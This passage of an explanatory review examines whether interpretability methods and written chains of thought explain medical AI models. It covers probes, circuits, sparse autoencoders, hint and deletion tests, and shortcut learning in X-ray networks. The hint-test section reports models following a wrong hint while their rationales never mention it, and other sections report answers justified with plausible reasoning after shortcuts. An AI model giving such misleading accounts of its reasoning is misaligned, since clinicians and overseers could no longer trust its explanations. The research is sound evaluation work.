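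In the study by Basu and colleagues, Qwen detected some of the hazards that were counted as missed. The researchers counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor", so an answer that advised staff to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" did not count. With a refined list, sensitivity rose from 45 to 73 percent. The researchers built the separator by comparing detected hazards with missed ones, so it may partly have captured the difference between two ways of phrasing the same advice.

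Another problem is where the cases came from. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing the style of writing. Consider a rule that ranks every physician-written case above every real message and knows nothing else. For a random hazard and a random benign case, there are three possibilities:

- The hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real, so the rule ranks them correctly. This happens in 67.3 percent of pairs.
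- Both come from the same source, so the rule has to guess. This happens in 30.5 percent of pairs, and half of the guesses are right.
- The hazard is real and the benign case is physician-written, so the rule is wrong. This happens in 2.2 percent of pairs.

The AUROC is 67.3 + 15.2 = 82.5 percent, or about 0.83, without any medical information.

However, the source of the cases cannot fully explain the probe's result. The cases form 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 680 of these pairs in the wrong order. Even if all of those errors were among the 8,976 pairs in which the physician wrote both cases, the AUROC for those pairs would be about 0.92, so the probe must have picked up something about the hazards themselves. The result is much less certain for the real messages. They form only 2,256 pairs, so if all the errors were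 there, the AUROC would be as low as 0.70. Basu and colleagues report the probe's performance only for both sources combined, although a hospital would need the model to sort real messages.

It is also doubtful that the probe shows what the model "knows". Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer the researchers tested, so most of the information it uses is available before the model has done much processing, perhaps from individual words such as the names of drugs or symptoms. A separate program that counted words might do nearly as well. The researchers also trained the probe with the physicians' labels, so it may have learned to recognize hazards in a way the model never did.

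The sparse autoencoder's failure is hard to interpret for a different reason. The researchers trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 10 million tokens for autoencoders of similar size. About 1,455 features were active for a typical token, which is not very sparse. Many of the 3,695 features that the researchers linked to hazards may respond to the physician's writing style.

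Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the intervention may have been too weak, since changing either hazard features or random ones did not alter any result, even at double strength.

The study is good evidence that these methods, applied in this way, do not reliably repair a triage model. It is weaker evidence that the model had detected the hazards but didn't use that information. In *Decodable but Not Corrected*, steering also failed to repair answers whose errors a probe could detect. A failed repair may mean that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, or that the researchers steered in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer. Basu and colleagues propose a use for the probe that doesn't depend on knowing why the repair failed. A hospital could run it as a separate monitor and have a person review the cases it flags.

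### Several circuits can fit the same behavior

Even a perfect set of interventions might not lead to a single explanation. Researchers call a part of a network responsible for a behavior a circuit. They usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the model and checking whether the outputs stay the same, but several different circuits can pass this test.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example, which can be turned into a medical one. Suppose a network has six parts and takes two yes-or-no inputs, headache and high blood pressure:

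| Part | Its output is 1 when |
|---|---|
| 1 | blood pressure is high |
| 2 and 3 | the patient has a headache |
| 4 and 5 | exactly one of the two findings is present |
| 6 | never |

The network raises an alert if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 always cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network raises an alert exactly when blood pressure is high.

Part 1 on its own would do the same, and so would parts 2 and 4 together. If the patient has only a headache, parts 2 and 4 both output 1, and an even number of 1s gives no alert. If she has only high blood pressure, only part 4 outputs 1. If she has both findings, only part 2 does. One expert could therefore say that the model reads the blood pressure directly, and another that it combines the headache with a comparison of the two findings. Both circuits match the network for every possible patient.

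Removing parts from the full network does not show whether the traced steps produce the conclusion. The network never raises an alert without part 1, and without part 2 it raises one when exactly one finding is present. Both parts therefore look essential, although each belongs to a circuit that works without the other part.

Researchers have found the same ambiguity in small trained networks, where several algorithms can match a network's computation perfectly, and a single algorithm can match different parts of the network. These results depend on how the tests define a match, so stricter tests might rule out some of the algorithms. Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Others want every explanation to pass several kinds of test.

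The ambiguity matters to a doctor who is told "The model never processed the headache," because that claim is true under only one of the circuits. It doesn't matter for the claim "The alert depends only on blood pressure," which is true under both.

Hadad and colleagues respond by testing circuits more strictly. Most researchers compare a circuit with the model on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use software that can prove that the circuit's output stays close to the model's for every input within a certain range, such as every image whose pixels differ only slightly from a given one. In their experiments, circuits found by sampling could fail after tiny changes to the input. Their method excludes such circuits, but more than one circuit may still remain. They tested it on standard image networks from verification research, not on language models.

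### Features that change from one training run to the next

The features in an explanation can also vary, because training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary for the same model and data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Only 30 percent of the features appeared in more than one run. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

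The problem seems to get worse as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares pairs of dictionaries that differ only in their random start:

| Features in the dictionary | Share with a match in the other dictionary |
|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

These percentages depend on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, requires a cosine similarity above 0.7, and its stricter version requires both the encoder and the decoder to match. The paper proposes adding a penalty on the weights during training to make features more reproducible.

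Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more reassuring interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run and found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. Most unstable features responded to rare details of wording and had little effect individually. As a group, they still reflected structure that was the same from run to run, but each dictionary split it into different features.

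This may reassure a doctor less when the disease is rare. A feature for a common condition such as pneumonia may well reappear in a second dictionary, but a feature for a rare disease might not. The rare feature's effect on an average text is also a poor guide to its effect on texts about the few patients who have that disease.

Huang and colleagues found another weakness of rare features: they can disappear when someone rewords the text. They studied autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. On GPT-2, an older language model, they checked whether the features active for a text stayed active for a paraphrase. Common features nearly always did. Rare ones stayed active 65 percent of the time in a smaller autoencoder and 59 percent in a larger one.

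The main cause was the number of features the autoencoder kept. When that number rose from 32 to 128, the rate at which rare features survived rewording fell from 65 to 50 percent, even though the autoencoder reproduced the activations more accurately. Many rare features score just above the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push them below it.

If one doctor writes "proteinuria" and another writes "protein in the urine", an expert might see a rare kidney feature in only one of the explanations, even though the model may have processed the two notes in almost the same way. Huang and colleagues changed the training so that active features stay ranked above other features when the text is paraphrased. This raised the share of rare features that remained after paraphrasing by about 9 percentage points. An expert can also reword the note a few times and report only the features that appear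 every time.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

A small circuit is easier to understand, but finding the smallest one may take too long. A network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 subsets, far too many to test one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a better method could avoid testing them all.

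Many versions of the problem of finding a small circuit within a network probably have no efficient solution. One version asks for a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the network for a single input, such as one patient's data. This version has been proved NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance of it in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. It remains hard even for networks with few layers. Many versions are also hard to approximate, so no efficient method guarantees a circuit close to the smallest.

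The proofs cover the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, which are also a component of language models. A particular medical network could be much easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case is still informative because practical methods often give conflicting results or produce circuits that do not match the model.

They also show that an easier goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible. Such a circuit reproduces the behavior and contains at least one part known to be essential, though it may also include unnecessary parts. An algorithm can find one by removing half of the parts, checking whether the rest still works, and then removing more or restoring some, until it reaches a part whose removal breaks the circuit. For a network with a million parts, this takes about 20 checks.

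Hadad and colleagues describe a slower method that removes one part at a time and stops when every remaining part is essential. With a million parts, this could take up to a trillion checks, and the result may still not be the smallest circuit. In the blood pressure example, the method could stop at parts 1, 2 and 3, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But if parts 2 and 3 are removed together, part 1 works on its own. An expert who reported all three parts could truthfully say that the circuit fails without the headache signal in part 2, but the doctor would be wrong to conclude that the alert depends on headaches.

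## Using the model's own written reasoning

A language model can also write its own explanation, such as when a doctor asks it for a diagnosis and the reasons for it. Researchers call reasoning that a model writes before or alongside its answer a chain of thought. Whether an expert can use the model's written reasoning to explain its conclusion depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### Reasoning written before and after the answer

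Each token that a language model writes depends on the text before it. Suppose the model writes "Fever and crackles suggest pneumonia" and then "Diagnosis: pneumonia". While it computes the diagnosis, attention can bring in information from the earlier sentence, so the reasoning may have affected the conclusion. If the model gives the diagnosis first and a doctor then asks why, the reasons it gives cannot have affected the diagnosis. They may still be right, but the model generated them from text that already included the diagnosis.

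Some commercial models write long reasoning that the company hides, and users see only a summary. The model may have written that summary after reaching its answer, even if the summary appears above the answer.

Asking models to reason before they answer seems to change their answers. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages. When asked for step-by-step reasoning first, 82 of the models scored lower on average than when asked for the answer alone. GPT-4o's average score fell by 3.5 points. Some of the drop may come from the different instructions, but the result suggests that the written reasoning itself can affect the answer.

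Even reasoning that affects the answer can leave out the information that led to that answer. The patient's notes stay in the prompt while the model writes, so they can affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. Suppose a referral letter says "I suspect pneumonia". The letter could directly raise the score for "pneumonia". It could also lead the model to write one-sided reasoning that lists the fever and the crackles but not the letter. A doctor who read this reasoning would think the model had relied on those findings alone.

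### Removing or altering a step

To test whether the reasoning affects the answer, researchers edit it and let the model continue from the edited version:

1. Have the model write its reasoning and its answer.
2. Remove the answer, and delete or change one step of the reasoning.
3. Give the model the question and the edited reasoning, and let it write a new answer.
4. Repeat this with reasoning that is reworded but means the same, to see how often any change of wording alters the answer.

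In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this test on 14 models, with 200 questions from each of up to four medical benchmarks. They cut the reasoning off partway, deleted steps, reordered them and replaced decisive words. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also answered without writing any reasoning, and typically did about as well. The researchers call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not cause the final answer. They do not call it unfaithful, because unfaithful reasoning would also have to misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

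The result is hard to interpret. Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The model can also work out a deleted step again from the full question, which it still has. Eleven of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and all of them answered multiple-choice questions that they could often get right without writing anything. Reasoning may matter more for problems that a model can't solve without it.

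### Using the reasoning or deferring to it

Reversing a finding is a stronger edit than deleting it. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and colleagues (2026) tested such reversals on LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, two models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered 1,000 questions about scans, and the main results come from the roughly 500 per model with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no. Another language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side or size of a finding, and worked out which answer the edited text implied. The researchers then counted how often the medical model gave that answer.

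If the answer follows the edit, the model may be using its reasoning, or it may simply defer to any text it receives. To separate the two, the researchers presented the same edited text in different ways:

| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer | MedGemma gave the implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the position of its own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As "evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
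| As "evidence", without that instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

MedGemma deferred somewhat, following the text 9 percentage points more often when told to trust it, and slightly more often when it was attributed to a senior radiologist rather than a student. LLaVA-Med showed neither effect. Both models followed the text most often when it was placed where their own reasoning would go. Harmless rewording in that position changed only 3.3 percent of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5 percent of MedGemma's.

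However, the reasoning was very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is "Is the heart enlarged?" and the edited reasoning is "The heart is of normal size", the reasoning practically contains the answer. The experiment shows that these models usually give answers that agree with the reasoning they are given, but not that they needed written reasoning to reach their original answers.

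This also explains why the results differ so much from those of Xu and colleagues. After a deletion, the question and the remaining steps still support the same answer, whereas a reversal adds text that contradicts it. Altering a step can therefore change the answer even when the model could have reached the original answer without that step.

The models' answers followed edits to some details of the reasoning much more often than others. When the edit changed whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med's answer followed in 86 percent of cases and MedGemma's in 74 percent. When the edit swapped left and right, their answers followed in only 17 and 47 percent, though these results come from just 29 and 38 cases. A doctor who reads the correct side in the reasoning should therefore still check the side in the answer, since confusing left and right can lead to surgery in the wrong place.

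### Removing the facts that the reasoning cites

Outsiders often can't replace a commercial model's own reasoning with edited text. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each gave up to five reasoning steps per question, and each step had to include an exact quote from the question. The researchers blacked out one quote at a time and asked the question again. On average, the answer changed after 10 percent of these removals for ChatGPT, 12 percent for Claude and 11 percent for Gemini.

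They describe this as removing reasoning steps, but they blacked out text in the question, not in the model's reasoning. The test therefore shows whether the answer depends on a fact the model cited, but not whether writing the step affected the answer.

Their published example also shows why the figure may be too low. A six-month-old boy with light skin and silver hair has had repeated bacterial infections, and his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The first removal blacks out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times for bacterial infections, so the model loses almost no information.

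A more general problem is that several findings can each be enough for the same answer, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a model would name this syndrome from either the silver hair or the blood cells:

| Removed from the question | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Chediak-Higashi syndrome |
| Silver hair | Chediak-Higashi syndrome |
| Blood cells | Chediak-Higashi syndrome |
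| Both | another diagnosis |

If the model needs at least one of two findings, removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. A Shapley value would split the credit equally between them. Five cited facts give 31 possible sets to remove, so it is feasible to test every set for a short rationale. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single removals give only a lower bound on the share of cited facts that played a part. An expert can say that about a tenth of the cited facts were individually necessary, but not that the rest played no part.

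Removals lowered accuracy for all three models, from 92 to 90 percent for ChatGPT, from 86 to 78 for Claude and from 89 to 84 for Gemini. The study nonetheless reports that removals helped more often than they harmed, and treats this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. When ChatGPT's original answer was wrong, 31 percent of removals corrected it, and when it was right, only 5 percent made it wrong. But only 8 of its 100 original answers were wrong, so across all the questions the removals gained the equivalent of about 2.5 correct answers and lost about 4.6.

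Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models, including GPT-4o-mini and the 27-billion-weight version of MedGemma. For each of 150 MedQA questions, a model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed after 23.3 percent of the removals. Correct answers changed less often (21 percent) than incorrect ones (40 percent), and answers that a model gave consistently also changed less often. The researchers suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

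Overdetermination could produce the same pattern, because easy questions often contain several clues that are each enough to give the answer. For MiniMax-M2.5, removing a concept changed 3.5 percent of answers to easy questions and 38 percent of answers to hard ones. Chance is another possible cause, since OpenBioLLM-8B gave the same answer in only 73 percent of repeated runs of an unchanged question. If the removal runs were equally random, some answers changed for reasons unrelated to the missing concept, which would happen most often when the model was unsure.

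Some of the removals are also hard to interpret. In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini infers DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The paper counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept whose removal changed the answer. But the paper's summary of the case does not mention the syndrome, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

### Changing a clinical fact

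Another test changes a fact about the patient, has the model start again, and checks whether the reasoning and the answer change together. Xu and colleagues changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", for example, or swapped "acute" and "chronic", or altered the patient's age or sex. For the 11 models whose reasoning they had saved, their figures imply these four outcomes:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
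|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

A keyword search checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new fact. When a language model classified the reasoning by meaning instead, the largest group grew slightly, to 74.3 percent.

That group is hard to interpret. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5 percent of them neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. Keeping the same answer was therefore usually reasonable, and good reasoning can leave out a detail that makes no difference. But in some cases the reasoning was plainly wrong. After the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning about the acute form.

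The 16.6 percent is more worrying for anyone who wants to explain an answer. In these cases the edit changed the answer, but the reasoning did not mention the new fact. A doctor comparing two such patients could not learn from the reasoning why the model treated them differently. A stricter test would use only edits that clinicians agree should change the answer, so that an unchanged answer would clearly be an error.

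### Inserting a hint

In a hint test, the researchers know one cause of the answer because they put it there. They ask a question normally, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer:

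| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtler references. A line that states the correct answer is also close to an instruction, so a passing remark in a referral letter would probably have less influence. Even so, anyone reading the rationales from ChatGPT or Gemini would have seen arguments for a wrong answer with no sign that it came from the hint. Claude chose the wrong option in 80 percent of cases, whether or not its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

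### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's answer. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An explanation is faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they lead to the answer. It does not have to list every calculation.
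2. Chains of thought often fail this standard. In one set of hint tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have added two numbers digit by digit, but an attribution graph showed that it had partly relied on memorized sums.
3. These failures have a lasting cause. A model computes along many routes at once, while a text can describe only one line of reasoning at a time.
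4. Readers often can't detect the failures, because unfaithful reasoning can be perfectly coherent.
5. People should therefore verify a chain of thought by other means before they treat it as an explanation.

They also examined how researchers use chains of thought in 35 recent medical papers. In 14 of them, the central claims depended on the written reasoning reflecting the model's computation.

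Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of the argument and mainly dispute the evidence for step 2. They argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They tested this on general-knowledge questions, mostly with small models. Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer:

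direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer. The model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. Suppose the hint is a referral letter and the hinted answer is "pneumonia". The probability of "pneumonia" is 0.10 with the old reasoning and no letter, 0.40 with the old reasoning and the letter, and 0.55 with the new reasoning and no letter. The direct effect of the letter is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and its indirect effect through the reasoning is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The new reasoning would then strongly affect the diagnosis, even if it never mentioned the letter.

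Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind for all three small models when the hint was a professor's opinion. For a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the effect was negative when the hint was hidden in the formatting, meaning the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely. These results show that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it, so the reasoning is not always an after-the-fact justification.

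Another of their arguments is weaker. They generated many chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model, when the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90 percent after 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out only for lack of space. But if each chain had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 89 percent. A doctor normally reads one rationale, which would probably not mention the hint. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable, with a recall of only 31 percent.

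The two papers disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they too recommend other tests. The papers mainly disagree about whether leaving out an important cause makes an explanation unfaithful. The omission matters to a doctor under either definition. If the referral letter influenced both the reasoning and the diagnosis, the doctor needs to know, because the model's answer is then not an independent second opinion.

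Step 3 also creates a problem for Barez and colleagues, who treat a step as irrelevant if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. They also describe backup routes that take over when one route is blocked. If the backup starts working only after the deletion, the deleted step may well have produced the original answer. Backup routes therefore weaken deletion tests as evidence that a step did nothing, though they support the claim that written reasoning is incomplete.

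Evidence from inside the models also suggests that written reasoning can be incomplete. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on five open models and four sets of non-medical questions to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing these features lowered the probability of the answer, yet the concepts they represented did not always appear in the written reasoning. The researchers studied only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the result may not hold for problems that require reasoning.

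Medical evidence is still thin because these medical studies all used multiple-choice questions or short questions about images. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that faithfulness is the least well covered of the six aspects it considers. Nobody has established how often a rationale about a long, real patient record omits what drove the conclusion.

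### What a clinician can take from a rationale

A doctor can check the claims in a model's written rationale without knowing whether the rationale reflects the model's computations. Suppose a model recommends paracetamol for a patient's back pain and writes, "She takes warfarin. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin, so paracetamol is safer." The doctor can check the first claim against the medication list and the second against a drug reference. The doctor can then judge whether the conclusion holds for this patient, who might have a condition that makes paracetamol riskier, such as liver disease.

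If the claims are true, the doctor has a good reason to prescribe paracetamol, even if the model reached its answer in some other way. But the doctor can't yet tell the patient that the model chose paracetamol because of the warfarin. An engineer could test that by deleting every mention of warfarin from the notes and running the model again. If the answer stayed the same, the warfarin might still have mattered, since another fact, such as kidney disease, could rule out ibuprofen on its own.

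A rationale may leave out something important, so checking what it says is not enough. Wu and colleagues found that models did better when their reasoning covered more of the medical concepts in the record. Numbers, units and abbreviations for lab tests were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to check the figures carefully and then search the record for relevant findings that the rationale does not mention.

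People, especially patients, can't reliably judge a rationale's accuracy by how convincing it sounds. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers clearly more accurate than the other two models', but the laypeople found all three models' answers about equally trustworthy.

A second model can give the same answer as the first without supporting its rationale. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models chose the same answer 81 percent of the time, but on average only 9 percent of the concepts they cited overlapped. The overlap may be low partly because the models used different names for the same concept. But even a single model asked the same question ten times cited mostly different concepts from run to run. If two rationales support the same diagnosis with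 different findings, the doctor has two sets of claims to check.

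## From the model's operations to a medical reason

Suppose tests show that an X-ray network reports pneumonia when the lower right lung is bright. This describes the network accurately, but it does not give a doctor a medical reason for the conclusion. The brightness could be fluid in the lung or come from the settings of a scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. An expert has to know about lungs, scanners and the source of the training images to tell which it is.

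What the model responded to may be a recognized sign of the disease. It may instead be a shortcut, or a real sign that medicine has not yet described. The evidence needed is different in each case:

| What the model responded to | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| A recognized sign | Changing only that sign moves the output in the direction a doctor would expect, including on patients from other hospitals |
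| A shortcut | Changing only the cue moves the output, and the model does worse where the cue no longer goes with the disease |
| A real sign without a name | The model still works after researchers rule out shortcuts and known signs, a direct measurement of the new sign predicts the disease in new patients, and laboratory work explains why |

### Pneumonia networks that recognized the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images with pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the software that labeled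 that hospital's reports also counted possible cases.

This difference gave a network a shortcut. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUROC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined images. A copy of CheXNet trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the same images. On each hospital's images alone, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

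The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians use to mark a patient's left or right side. The tokens were probably not the only clue, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 areas, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. However, the activations for one area also depend on pixels outside it, so some of these areas may also reflect the token.

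A network that can recognize a hospital does not necessarily use this ability to diagnose pneumonia. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
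|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the networks did better on new patients from the same two hospitals and worse on patients in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

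A hospital can't avoid the problem by training a network only on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays from the wards and the emergency department without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

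### COVID-19 networks that relied on markers and positioning

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a data set of this kind from 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They made a second set from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, includes a fuller version of the study, which a journal published in 2021, with these results:

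| Training data | AUROC on new images from the same sources | AUROC on the other data set |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and the NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other data set. The drop could also have had causes other than shortcuts. For example, X-rays printed in papers may show unusually clear disease, while some Spanish patients had a positive test but normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. It also appeared in all ten network designs they tried.

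Heat maps then suggested what the networks might be using. Some highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm.

Next, the researchers trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. To make an X-ray look positive, the model made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect. But it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders when converting images. These changes show how the two sources of X-rays differ, though the COVID-19 networks might not use those differences. However, the networks reliably reversed their conclusions on the generated images, so the changes must have included most of what they relied on.

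The most direct evidence came from editing one thing at a time. The researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 edits of the same size with randomly chosen patches:

| Edit | Log-odds of COVID-19 before | Log-odds after | Random edits with a larger effect |
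|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |

The new marker raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to 50 percent. The estimate for the positive image was still 99 percent after the swap, so its original marker was only part of the reason the model classified it as positive. The researchers confirmed both effects on a random sample of X-rays.

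Removing one shortcut may not help if the network can use another. When the researchers cropped the markers out of the images and trained new networks, performance on the other data set did not improve. Better training data, with positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals and the same period, raised the AUROC on the other data set from 0.70 to 0.80, even though there were only about a twentieth as many training images.

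Testing a network at an outside hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. In both data sets, for example, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19, and networks can recognize a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. The link between the tube and the condition is real but results from treatment, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. A network that relies on the tube could therefore do well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

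Later studies have looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one type of shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, which could still contain other types of shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduces free software that screens large X-ray collections. It cites shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19.

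### The right region but the wrong property

If the COVID-19 heat maps had highlighted only the lungs, they would have looked reassuring. But a network can look at the right region and use the wrong property of it. Suppose two invented networks produce the same heat map for an X-ray, with the lower right lung highlighted. One responds to how cloudy the lung is, and the other to how sharp the image is there:

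| Version of the X-ray | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Less cloudy, equally sharp | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Equally cloudy, sharper | 0.89 | 0.20 |

Cloudiness is a sign of pneumonia, while sharpness depends largely on the scanner and on how the hospital processed the image. Both are properties of the same pixels, so an expert can't use a heat map to distinguish a network that relies on cloudiness from one that relies on sharpness, even if the map passes every sanity check. The expert can distinguish them by changing one property at a time and observing how each network's output changes.

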